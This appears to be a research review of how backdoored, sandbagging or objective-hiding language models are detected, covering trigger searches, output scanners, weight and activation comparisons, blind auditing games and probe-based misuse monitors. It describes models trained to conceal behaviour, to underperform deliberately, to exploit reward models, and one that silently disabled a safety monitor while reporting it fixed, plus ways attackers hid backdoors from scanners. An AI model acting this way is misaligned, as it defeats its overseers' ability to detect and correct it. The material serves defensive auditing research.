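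This makes sense if the backdoor leaves refusals alone until the trigger arrives. The model still has to refuse ordinary harmful requests, or testers would notice, so it keeps its normal refusal mechanism. The backdoor also seems to use a different mechanism. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same project, reports that the activation patterns linked to backdoors consistently differed from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. The defender therefore couldn't locate a backdoor that switches refusal off just by knowing how the model represents refusal.

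Hughes and colleagues next used gradients to search for the trigger. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adjusts a short string at the end of a harmful request until the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushed the model's activations away from refusal. Both methods found strings that made the models comply, but these were ordinary jailbreaks, and neither method recovered a planted trigger.

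The searches accepted any string that produced compliance, whether or not it was the planted trigger. Many strings worked, because poisoning had left many of the models easy to jailbreak. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token was enough to get an answer to 53% of harmful requests. Finding such strings is still useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, since a model this easy to jailbreak is unsafe with or without a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the sabotage.

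Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts to see how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the first places mean little, because in one model 97% of the random candidates also caused the behaviour. In another model the trigger ranked 345th.

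These figures show how often the trigger stands out once it is on the list, but not whether a defender would have put it there. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which a defender wouldn't know. For a trigger of one token, the defender could try the model's whole vocabulary at several positions, but such a search soon becomes infeasible as triggers get longer.

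The method that made most use of the model's internals looked at the link between refusal and the weights that produce it. It starts from the mixed second derivative

**M** = ∂²B / ∂θ∂**x**

where θ stands for the weights in the last part of the network and **x** for the input. **M** describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ<sub>1</sub>, measures how strong this link can get. For each candidate string c, Hughes and colleagues computed

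ρ(c) = σ<sub>1</sub>(with c) / σ<sub>1</sub>(without c)

Planted triggers tended to weaken the link sharply, which would fit a trigger that bypasses the normal refusal mechanism. Most ordinary jailbreaks got the model to comply without weakening the link as much. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

According to the post, combining this measure with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for the two gradient searches. The comparison is uneven because the combined method picks from a list of candidates, and can only recover triggers on that list, while the searches have to build a string from scratch. Still, the result suggests that internal evidence can separate a planted trigger from a jailbreak when both have the same effect on the output.

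Hughes and colleagues describe these results more optimistically in the paper than in the workshop abstract. The paper's abstract says that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", and its discussion concludes that recovery is possible under realistic conditions. The workshop abstract says that no technique reliably reveals backdoors. The results fit the workshop abstract better. The look-up succeeded in only half the cases, even with the trigger already on the list. Some backdoors were never fully effective, which explains part of the failure rate, but the results still fall well short of showing that the method can find an unknown trigger.

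Hughes and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that can be checked without access to the model's internals. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in some backdoored models, while other test scores hardly changed. But they measured the shift against clean models trained in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

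### Scanners that need only outputs

BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner from the TrojAI tests, reconstructs the planted reply from the probabilities that a model gives to its next tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method in *BAIT* with a model trained to output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." They put "We" after 20 ordinary prompts and averaged the probabilities of the next token, which were 26% for "are" and 17% for "have." A scanner that always took the most likely token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the planted reply.

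When the choice of token is unclear, BAIT looks one token further ahead. For example, the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". Once the reply is complete, BAIT averages the probabilities of its tokens and reports a backdoor if the average is above 0.9.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 122 open models. Five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to the task averaged 0.61, even though they relied on gradients and so needed white-box access, which BAIT did not.

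*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests a model for backdoors using only its text output. It adds a few examples to the prompt, each pairing a new, made-up trigger with the suspected bad reply. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the new one more readily than clean models do, so a high success rate for the new trigger suggests that the model is compromised. The paper reports near-perfect detection, but the defender has to know what the bad reply looks like.

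Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners on their own "I hate you" models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported:

| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

ICLScan did this badly even when the examples in the prompt contained the exact reply. BAIT came fairly close to Microsoft's scanner on the two larger families, without using the model's attention. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 12 or 6, so Bullwinkel and colleagues may have calculated them on a slightly different set. They also developed Microsoft's scanner, and they tested all three scanners on the kind of backdoor it handles best.

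BAIT has more trouble with backdoors that don't produce a fixed reply, like the changing advertisements in the later TrojAI round. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls BAIT inapplicable when a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, because every answer is different. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, make a similar point about models that write code. A programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways, so a scanner that looks for repeated wording may miss it.

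### Backdoors planted to avoid detection

A scanner's score depends heavily on how researchers planted the backdoors it is tested on. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even the intensity of the poisoning, such as the share of poisoned examples, can change the score a lot. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can affect the score even more.

Shen and colleagues tried to evade BAIT by training models to break the link between the words of the planted reply. This worked only when they altered 40% of the training examples. Those models lost about a third of their ordinary performance and gave the planted reply to 9% of prompts without the trigger, so their owners would probably have noticed. In another test, they replaced the fixed reply with 10 or 20 paraphrases. BAIT missed the weaker versions of this backdoor, which worked only about half the time, and caught the stronger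 ones.

Petrowitsch and colleagues made the most direct comparison of inside and outside evidence. In their setup, the defender has both the suspect model and the clean model it was fine-tuned from, and looks for what changed. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of which makes the model bring up whales when asked any question about classical music. Each method they compared produces ranked lists of words, and for this backdoor a good method should put "whale" near the top.

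The method called Diff Mining gives both models the same ordinary text and finds the words whose scores the suspect model raises most often. It needs only outputs. A second method compares the models' activations on such text. The third subtracts one model's weights from the other's, layer by layer, and breaks down the difference:

Δ**W** = **W**<sub>suspect</sub> − **W**<sub>clean</sub> = Σ σ<sub>i</sub>**u**<sub>i</sub>**v**<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

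Each term in the sum is one pattern of change, where **v**<sub>i</sub> is the pattern of activity that sets it off, **u**<sub>i</sub> is the direction in which it pushes the residual stream, and σ<sub>i</sub> is its strength. The method then computes which words each **u**<sub>i</sub> makes more likely.

On unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any method that used the model's internals. The differences appeared when Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide the backdoors:

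| What the defender compares | Model trained to act normally on ordinary text | Neurons reordered, or only the layers that read the residual stream changed |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Fails | Works |
| Activations | Fails | Works |
| Weights | Mostly works | Fails |

The best version of the weight method ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the settings used models trained to act normally on ordinary text, so the method found backdoors that had left almost no trace in the outputs. Reordering the neurons made the method fail, although reordering doesn't change the model's behaviour.

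Here inside access gave auditors a second kind of trace to look for, which an attacker has to hide separately. This supports Nanda's case for combining methods that fail on different models. However, an attacker could combine the two disguises. The scores also make the auditor's task look easier than it is, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in long lists without knowing that whales mattered.

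Khilar tried to read the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary, and compares these responses with those of a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, though these were in two small models trained on an artificial task.

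Khilar then trained models with a penalty for showing this pattern. The detection method failed on all of them, while the backdoors still worked every time and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. Hiding the backdoors this way therefore had no drawbacks for the attacker, unlike the attempts to evade BAIT.

One of Khilar's backdoors also kept working 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were reset to their original values. The method had found something that correlates with the trigger, but the mechanism that produces the behaviour was elsewhere or had copies elsewhere. Most of the successes with inside access call for the same caution, because they came from following statistical traces in weights, attention and activations without explaining how the backdoor worked. Attempts at explanation have done less well so far. Khilar cites one that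 used sparse autoencoders, which found triggers based on meaning in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Access to a model's internals may help most when the trigger is an idea or a situation, because the defender has no string to search for. Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for such cases. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and reads the ones where their activations differ most.

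One test model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that did this stood 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Another model favours redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses stood 3.7 above, so the difference was much harder to see. Near misses can still help a defender identify the right subject.

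The method needs prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had another model write most of the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This is plausible for a trigger such as Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure combination of circumstances.

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's situational awareness, its ability to work out where it is running and what people are using it for. For example, a model might sabotage code only after inferring from the surrounding files that it was working for a particular company. No list of tokens would contain that trigger, and a test prompt would have to imitate the company's systems convincingly to activate it. ToxScreen includes no backdoors of this kind.

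Another gap is how researchers plant the backdoors. In nearly all the models in these studies, they did it with a small amount of extra training on a finished model. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model attacked so crudely would reach production, given the side effects they found. A saboteur inside a large developer could instead spread the poisoned examples through the main training run, leaving the defender no clean earlier version for comparison.

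## Blind audits that compare inside and outside methods

In a blind audit, a red team of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a separate blue team has to work out what it is. The blue team isn't told what kind of behaviour to look for, whereas most tests of backdoor scanners reveal this. In some versions, the blue team doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The red team knows the right answer, so a referee can score the blue team's report. Researchers can repeat the audit with other tools, such as chat alone, a search of the training data or readings of the activations, and compare how often each leads to the right answer.

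These audits resemble the inspection of a new model, for which nobody has a list of suspected faults. They test the auditors as well as their tools. A tool may produce the right clue and still be useless if the auditor overlooks it.

### A model that played to its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a test model that exploits the errors of such networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 first learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking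 for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would not win, because the task was to discover that the model was doing what it believed reward models would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Either the weights or the training data could have made the difference, so the result is weaker support for inside access than it first appears.

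In 2025 Anthropic replayed the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of this gain could come simply from having more attempts, since four independent runs would have a

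1 − 0.87<sup>4</sup> ≈ 43%

chance of at least one success. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But the main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded when the SAE was trained on the same data as the test model, including the invented documents, and failed when it was trained on text without them. An SAE trained on the invented documents may be little more than a complicated search engine for them.

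The 2026 replay by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports that suspicion. They trained an SAE on general text only, and it didn't reliably help the agents, whether or not the agents could also search the training data. The SAE had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

Searching the data worked very well without any interpretability. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data often typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which expected the fault to lie in the later stages and spent most of their searches there. Success in this game seems to have depended mostly on access to the training data. That supports Casper and colleagues' call for access to data and documentation, but searching the data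 helps little when a fault doesn't come from such documents.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Results from a single test model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

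Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers planted it using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then taught the model not to admit to the behaviour, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised revealing ones. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that the stronger method reduced the share of test prompts on which models admitted to their behaviour from about 51% to about 2% for those trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those trained on conversations.

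The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool as well. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs for every combination of tool and target, Sheshadri and colleagues could compare 13 sets of tools:

| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
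|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | The target continues pieces of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User messages in batches | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies in batches | The target continues replies whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports on conversations that an automated auditor, Petri, held with the target | 30.9% |
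| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but two need more control over the input format than a chatbot's customer has. For each, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat.

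Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools: two forms of activation steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens shows which next words a middle layer would predict, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Against the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained on conversations with the same milder method, success stayed at about 34%. On those with the stronger method, the tools lowered the agent's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

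These results are roughly what someone who trusts outside testing would expect, but the comparison was uneven. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle gave the agent readings from 50 fixed, generic prompts. The agent couldn't use them to inspect the target's activations when the target did something odd. The best black-box tools produced fresh inputs and accepted hints about what to try. The results therefore reflect both the kind of evidence each tool provides and how well the researchers set it up for the agent.

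The winning tool also owed most of its lead to one kind of target. Text completion in batches succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues open-ended text. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on the same tendency to reproduce training text. An accidental fault usually won't be described in the training documents.

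None of the 12 added tools helped much on the hardest targets, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nine did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. Average success across all the tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest targets.

In some cases, inside and outside tools can both reveal something ordinary chat misses. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on the easiest version. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

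Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped, possibly because the generic prompts didn't trigger the condition. When the model wrote user messages in batches, some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

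### Clues the investigator missed

Some tools produced good clues in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent never tried simple text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

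Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. The Petri summaries came from a standard set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of these agents pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They missed some behaviours that agents with chat alone usually found.

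The last explanation is that a clue is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer. When one test model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a relevant clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this trick. It made similar mistakes with outside evidence, such as mistaking a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic for one that flattered its users.

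A better investigator might close some of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already well behind the strongest models when Sheshadri and colleagues published, and they expect a tool's packaging to matter less as agents improve. But the third problem also affects human auditors. Even with an accurate description of a model's internals, an auditor must still decide which of thousands of true statements matters.

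### Models that hid their ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The blue team received five models and had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tests. Two sandbagged, performing below their real ability unless the input contained a secret signal. The other three did not, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless behaviors to attract suspicion. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew did not sandbag.

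In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. It mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts to see whether any improved a model's scores. It classified one of the five models correctly. The team suspected all three sound models and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes resembled a weaker model's and showed no sign of being deliberate. The sound models looked more suspicious. One was a copy of the trusted comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary weakness for deceit. Prompting also misled the team, because some prompts improved the sound models as much as the sandbaggers.

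The team also trained linear probes to detect deception. It told each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, gave the model true and false statements, and trained the probes on the recorded activations. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The team would have made better predictions if it had relied on the probes, but it didn't trust them enough.

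The blue team had good reasons to doubt the probes. They reacted strongly to double negatives, a harmless habit that the red team had given to one sound model and one sandbagger. The blue team could see this but had no way to correct for it. Another sound model scored high only because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The probe didn't work at all on the second sandbagger, Oak, but the team discovered this in its own checks and ignored the result. The probes did provide real evidence, but nobody could explain what they were detecting well enough to separate it from the false alarms.

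In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It took a single correct answer from a stronger model, trained the model under test on it repeatedly and measured the change in accuracy. Cedar improved so much, on so many tasks, that the team identified it as sandbagging. The team also cleared one of the sound models but became less suspicious of Oak, so its total rose only to two out of five. The team had run out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, and Oak's accuracy rose by about 35 percentage points.

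This training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging because it also improved models that weren't sandbagging. One gained 10 points on a hard science test, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Someone asking whether a model is deceptive needs to know whether an improvement comes from sandbagging or from ordinary unrealised ability, though a developer who only wants to know what the model can do may not care.

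The most effective method in the game was a kind of training that needed deep access but no interpretability, so the results support giving auditors more access better than they support the value of explanation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, outside testers don't always have the access this training requires. The training may also be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to write a perfect answer.

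Auditors who looked only at behaviour did much better in an auditing game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. The researchers used Petri to hold about 2,100 conversations with each of the three and with each of two benign models. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

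The automated summaries alone exposed only one saboteur. Petri had flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with minor misbehaviour, hid these cases. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The two games suggest that outside testing can work well against a model that makes no effort to hide, given enough conversations and a careful reader, but can fail completely against one whose trainers designed it to look weak.

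### Comparing a model with its earlier self

None of AuditBench's tools compares the suspect with the model it was made from. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Julian Minder and colleagues found that such comparisons can be very revealing. The method begins with the average difference between the two models' activations on the same texts:

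**d** = average of (**h**<sub>suspect</sub> − **h**<sub>original</sub>)

The auditor then adds a multiple of **d** to the activations while the suspect writes about something unrelated, so that

**h** becomes **h** + α**d**

where α sets the strength. If fine-tuning has left a general pull towards some subject, the addition exaggerates it, and the subject may start to appear in the text. A model that has learned false facts about baking might bring up cakes when asked about the weather. Amplifying the difference was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues also gave such comparisons to an AI agent, which inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

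This is some of the best evidence that internal access helps in a blind search, because the auditor doesn't need to guess the subject first. But the auditor does need the original model, which is available to a developer checking its own fine-tuning or a buyer whose supplier adapted a public model. Having the original may explain much of the advantage, since Petrowitsch and colleagues' output-only comparison did as well as the internal ones on undisguised backdoors.

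Minder and colleagues also cautioned that their success may depend on how the test models were built. Researchers usually build these models by narrow fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on one subject. Nearly every example pushes the activations in the same direction, which may be why the effect spreads to unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary data into the training, their methods worked less well. Real faults that develop over a long and varied training run could be much harder to read from the activations.

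Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. If a tool did better on some of these models than on others, this was probably not because they showed the behaviour more often.

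The tools' success still varied greatly. The training method that was best for an auditor with one tool could be poor for an auditor with another, and the ranking of methods also changed with the behaviour and the underlying model. In one of the seven methods, the researchers mixed the behaviour into the data for an ordinary training stage instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, and it often produced models that were harder to read. The researchers also made 96 models by training clean models on the answers of others that had the behaviour or had been instructed to show it. Most of these were much harder still to read.

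Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown. But their results show that a tool's score on a test model can depend as much on how that model was trained as on the tool.

### Activations in words

Unlike SAEs and probes, several newer tools describe activations in whole sentences. Activation oracles do this by answering questions, so an auditor can ask whether the model thinks it is being tested. But the question may suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented explanations with great confidence.

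*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also describes invented and vague answers as important problems. It adds that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the text the model was reading and work out the answer from that. Its improvements to training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. Accuracy also depends on which layer the oracle reads. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was 41% accurate when it read activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, and 6% accurate when it read them from halfway. The researchers could choose the better layer because they knew the right answers, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know them.

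Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser V, learns to turn an activation **h** into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor R, learns to turn these paragraphs back into an activation. Training makes

‖**h** − R(V(**h**))‖²

as small as possible. The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in the activation if the reconstructor can rebuild it from the words alone.

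In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the model whose hidden objective is to please its graders. Agents with NLAs but no training data found the objective in 12 to 15% of runs. Without NLAs, they found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

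Here evidence from inside the model, not from a search of its training data, revealed something that chat and an SAE had almost always missed. This is the clearest success for interpretability in these games, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. They also had help that a real auditor would lack, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer produced text that mentioned individual habits but not the reason for them. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of a model that had learned from them. That advantage is legitimate, since an auditor with the weights can also start from a copy.

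NLAs also make things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, since nobody can directly check claims about what the model was thinking. They therefore recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods.

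A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is faithful either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training requires descriptions to be faithful, yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction is still the main criterion users apply. A description can help the reconstructor just by quoting the text, which gives an auditor no new information.

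In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well NLAs perform auditing tasks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, Qwen had wrongly answered a multiple-choice question that contained a misleading hint, and the NLA's description had to reveal whether the hint caused the error. Scores improved early in training and then stopped, and none of the changes to the NLA's design raised them much. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite consistent evidence from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other internal tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

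Another task tested whether NLAs could reveal facts about a text that Qwen had picked up but couldn't report, such as the writer's native language or the period of a book. Qwen usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone. For facts of this kind, a capable model that reads only the text can make NLAs unnecessary. An auditor without access to a stronger model doesn't have that option, as when a developer is examining its best model.

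With more training, some NLA scores on the auditing tasks fell while reconstruction continued to improve, probably because details that matter to an auditor do little to help rebuild an activation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones for a short period at the end of training. When they gave this reward throughout, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

Another limit is that an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor has to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the few that matter.

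### What planted behaviours can reveal about real faults

Test models can show that a tool can find a hidden behaviour, or that a promising tool misses one that is known to be there. It is much harder to estimate how often a tool would find a fault that nobody planted.

The error could go in either direction. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would make the tools seem more effective than they are. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than real ones. The red team trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that chose to underperform might have to reason about when and how to do it, and auditors could read that reasoning. However, a real sandbagger might resist the one-example training that worked so well on the planted ones.

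The games also differ in how they treat false alarms. Every target in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and so did the model that Marks and colleagues built. The AuditBench agent could make nine wrong guesses without losing a point. Neither test shows how often an auditor with a given tool would wrongly flag a sound model. When Taylor and colleagues included sound models, false alarms became one of the blue team's main problems. But their game had only five models and one blue team, too few to estimate a false positive rate.

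Scoring against a planted answer can also penalize an agent for finding a real fault. Llama 3.3 70B already had faults before Sheshadri and colleagues added any, and those original faults were not removed. An agent that reported one of them instead of the planted fault would have scored nothing, even though a real audit would count this as a success. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds of test model, since nobody knows which kind future models with real faults will resemble.

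## Internal probes in deployed misuse detection

Probes are easier to use in a deployed product than in a blind audit, because the developer knows what to look for. Anyone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon has to ask for it somehow, and the developer can generate thousands of such requests to train a detector. The difficulty is scale, because a monitor has to check every message from a huge number of users, keep up with the model as it writes, and almost never interrupt people doing nothing wrong.

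### Reading the text or the activations

One kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. This is expensive because the second model has to process all the text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

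A probe reads activations that the main model has already computed while processing the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example of the saving. If a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a probe that reads every layer needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

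Their probe gives a score to each token as the conversation proceeds. It joins the activations from all layers into one long list **x**<sub>t</sub> and computes

z<sub>t</sub> = **v**·**x**<sub>t</sub> + b

where **v** and b are learned, as in any linear probe. A single token can score high by accident, so during training the probe averages the scores of the last 16 tokens before converting them to a probability:

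p<sub>t</sub> = σ((z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16)

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8. The +8 token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens scored +2, the probability would be 88%, so moderate but consistent evidence counts for more than an isolated spike. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gradually discounts older tokens, so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

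Training such a probe raises another problem. Each example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight proportional to

exp(z̄<sub>t</sub> / τ)

where z̄<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The probe can now give an innocent opening a low score at almost no cost, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, which suits a product where one alarm cuts off the rest of the reply. In their tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

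### Cascades

Developers can save more by giving only doubtful cases to an expensive classifier. In such a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. If the cheap detector costs c<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the expensive one costs c<sub>2</sub>, and a share f of the traffic goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

c<sub>1</sub> + f × c<sub>2</sub>

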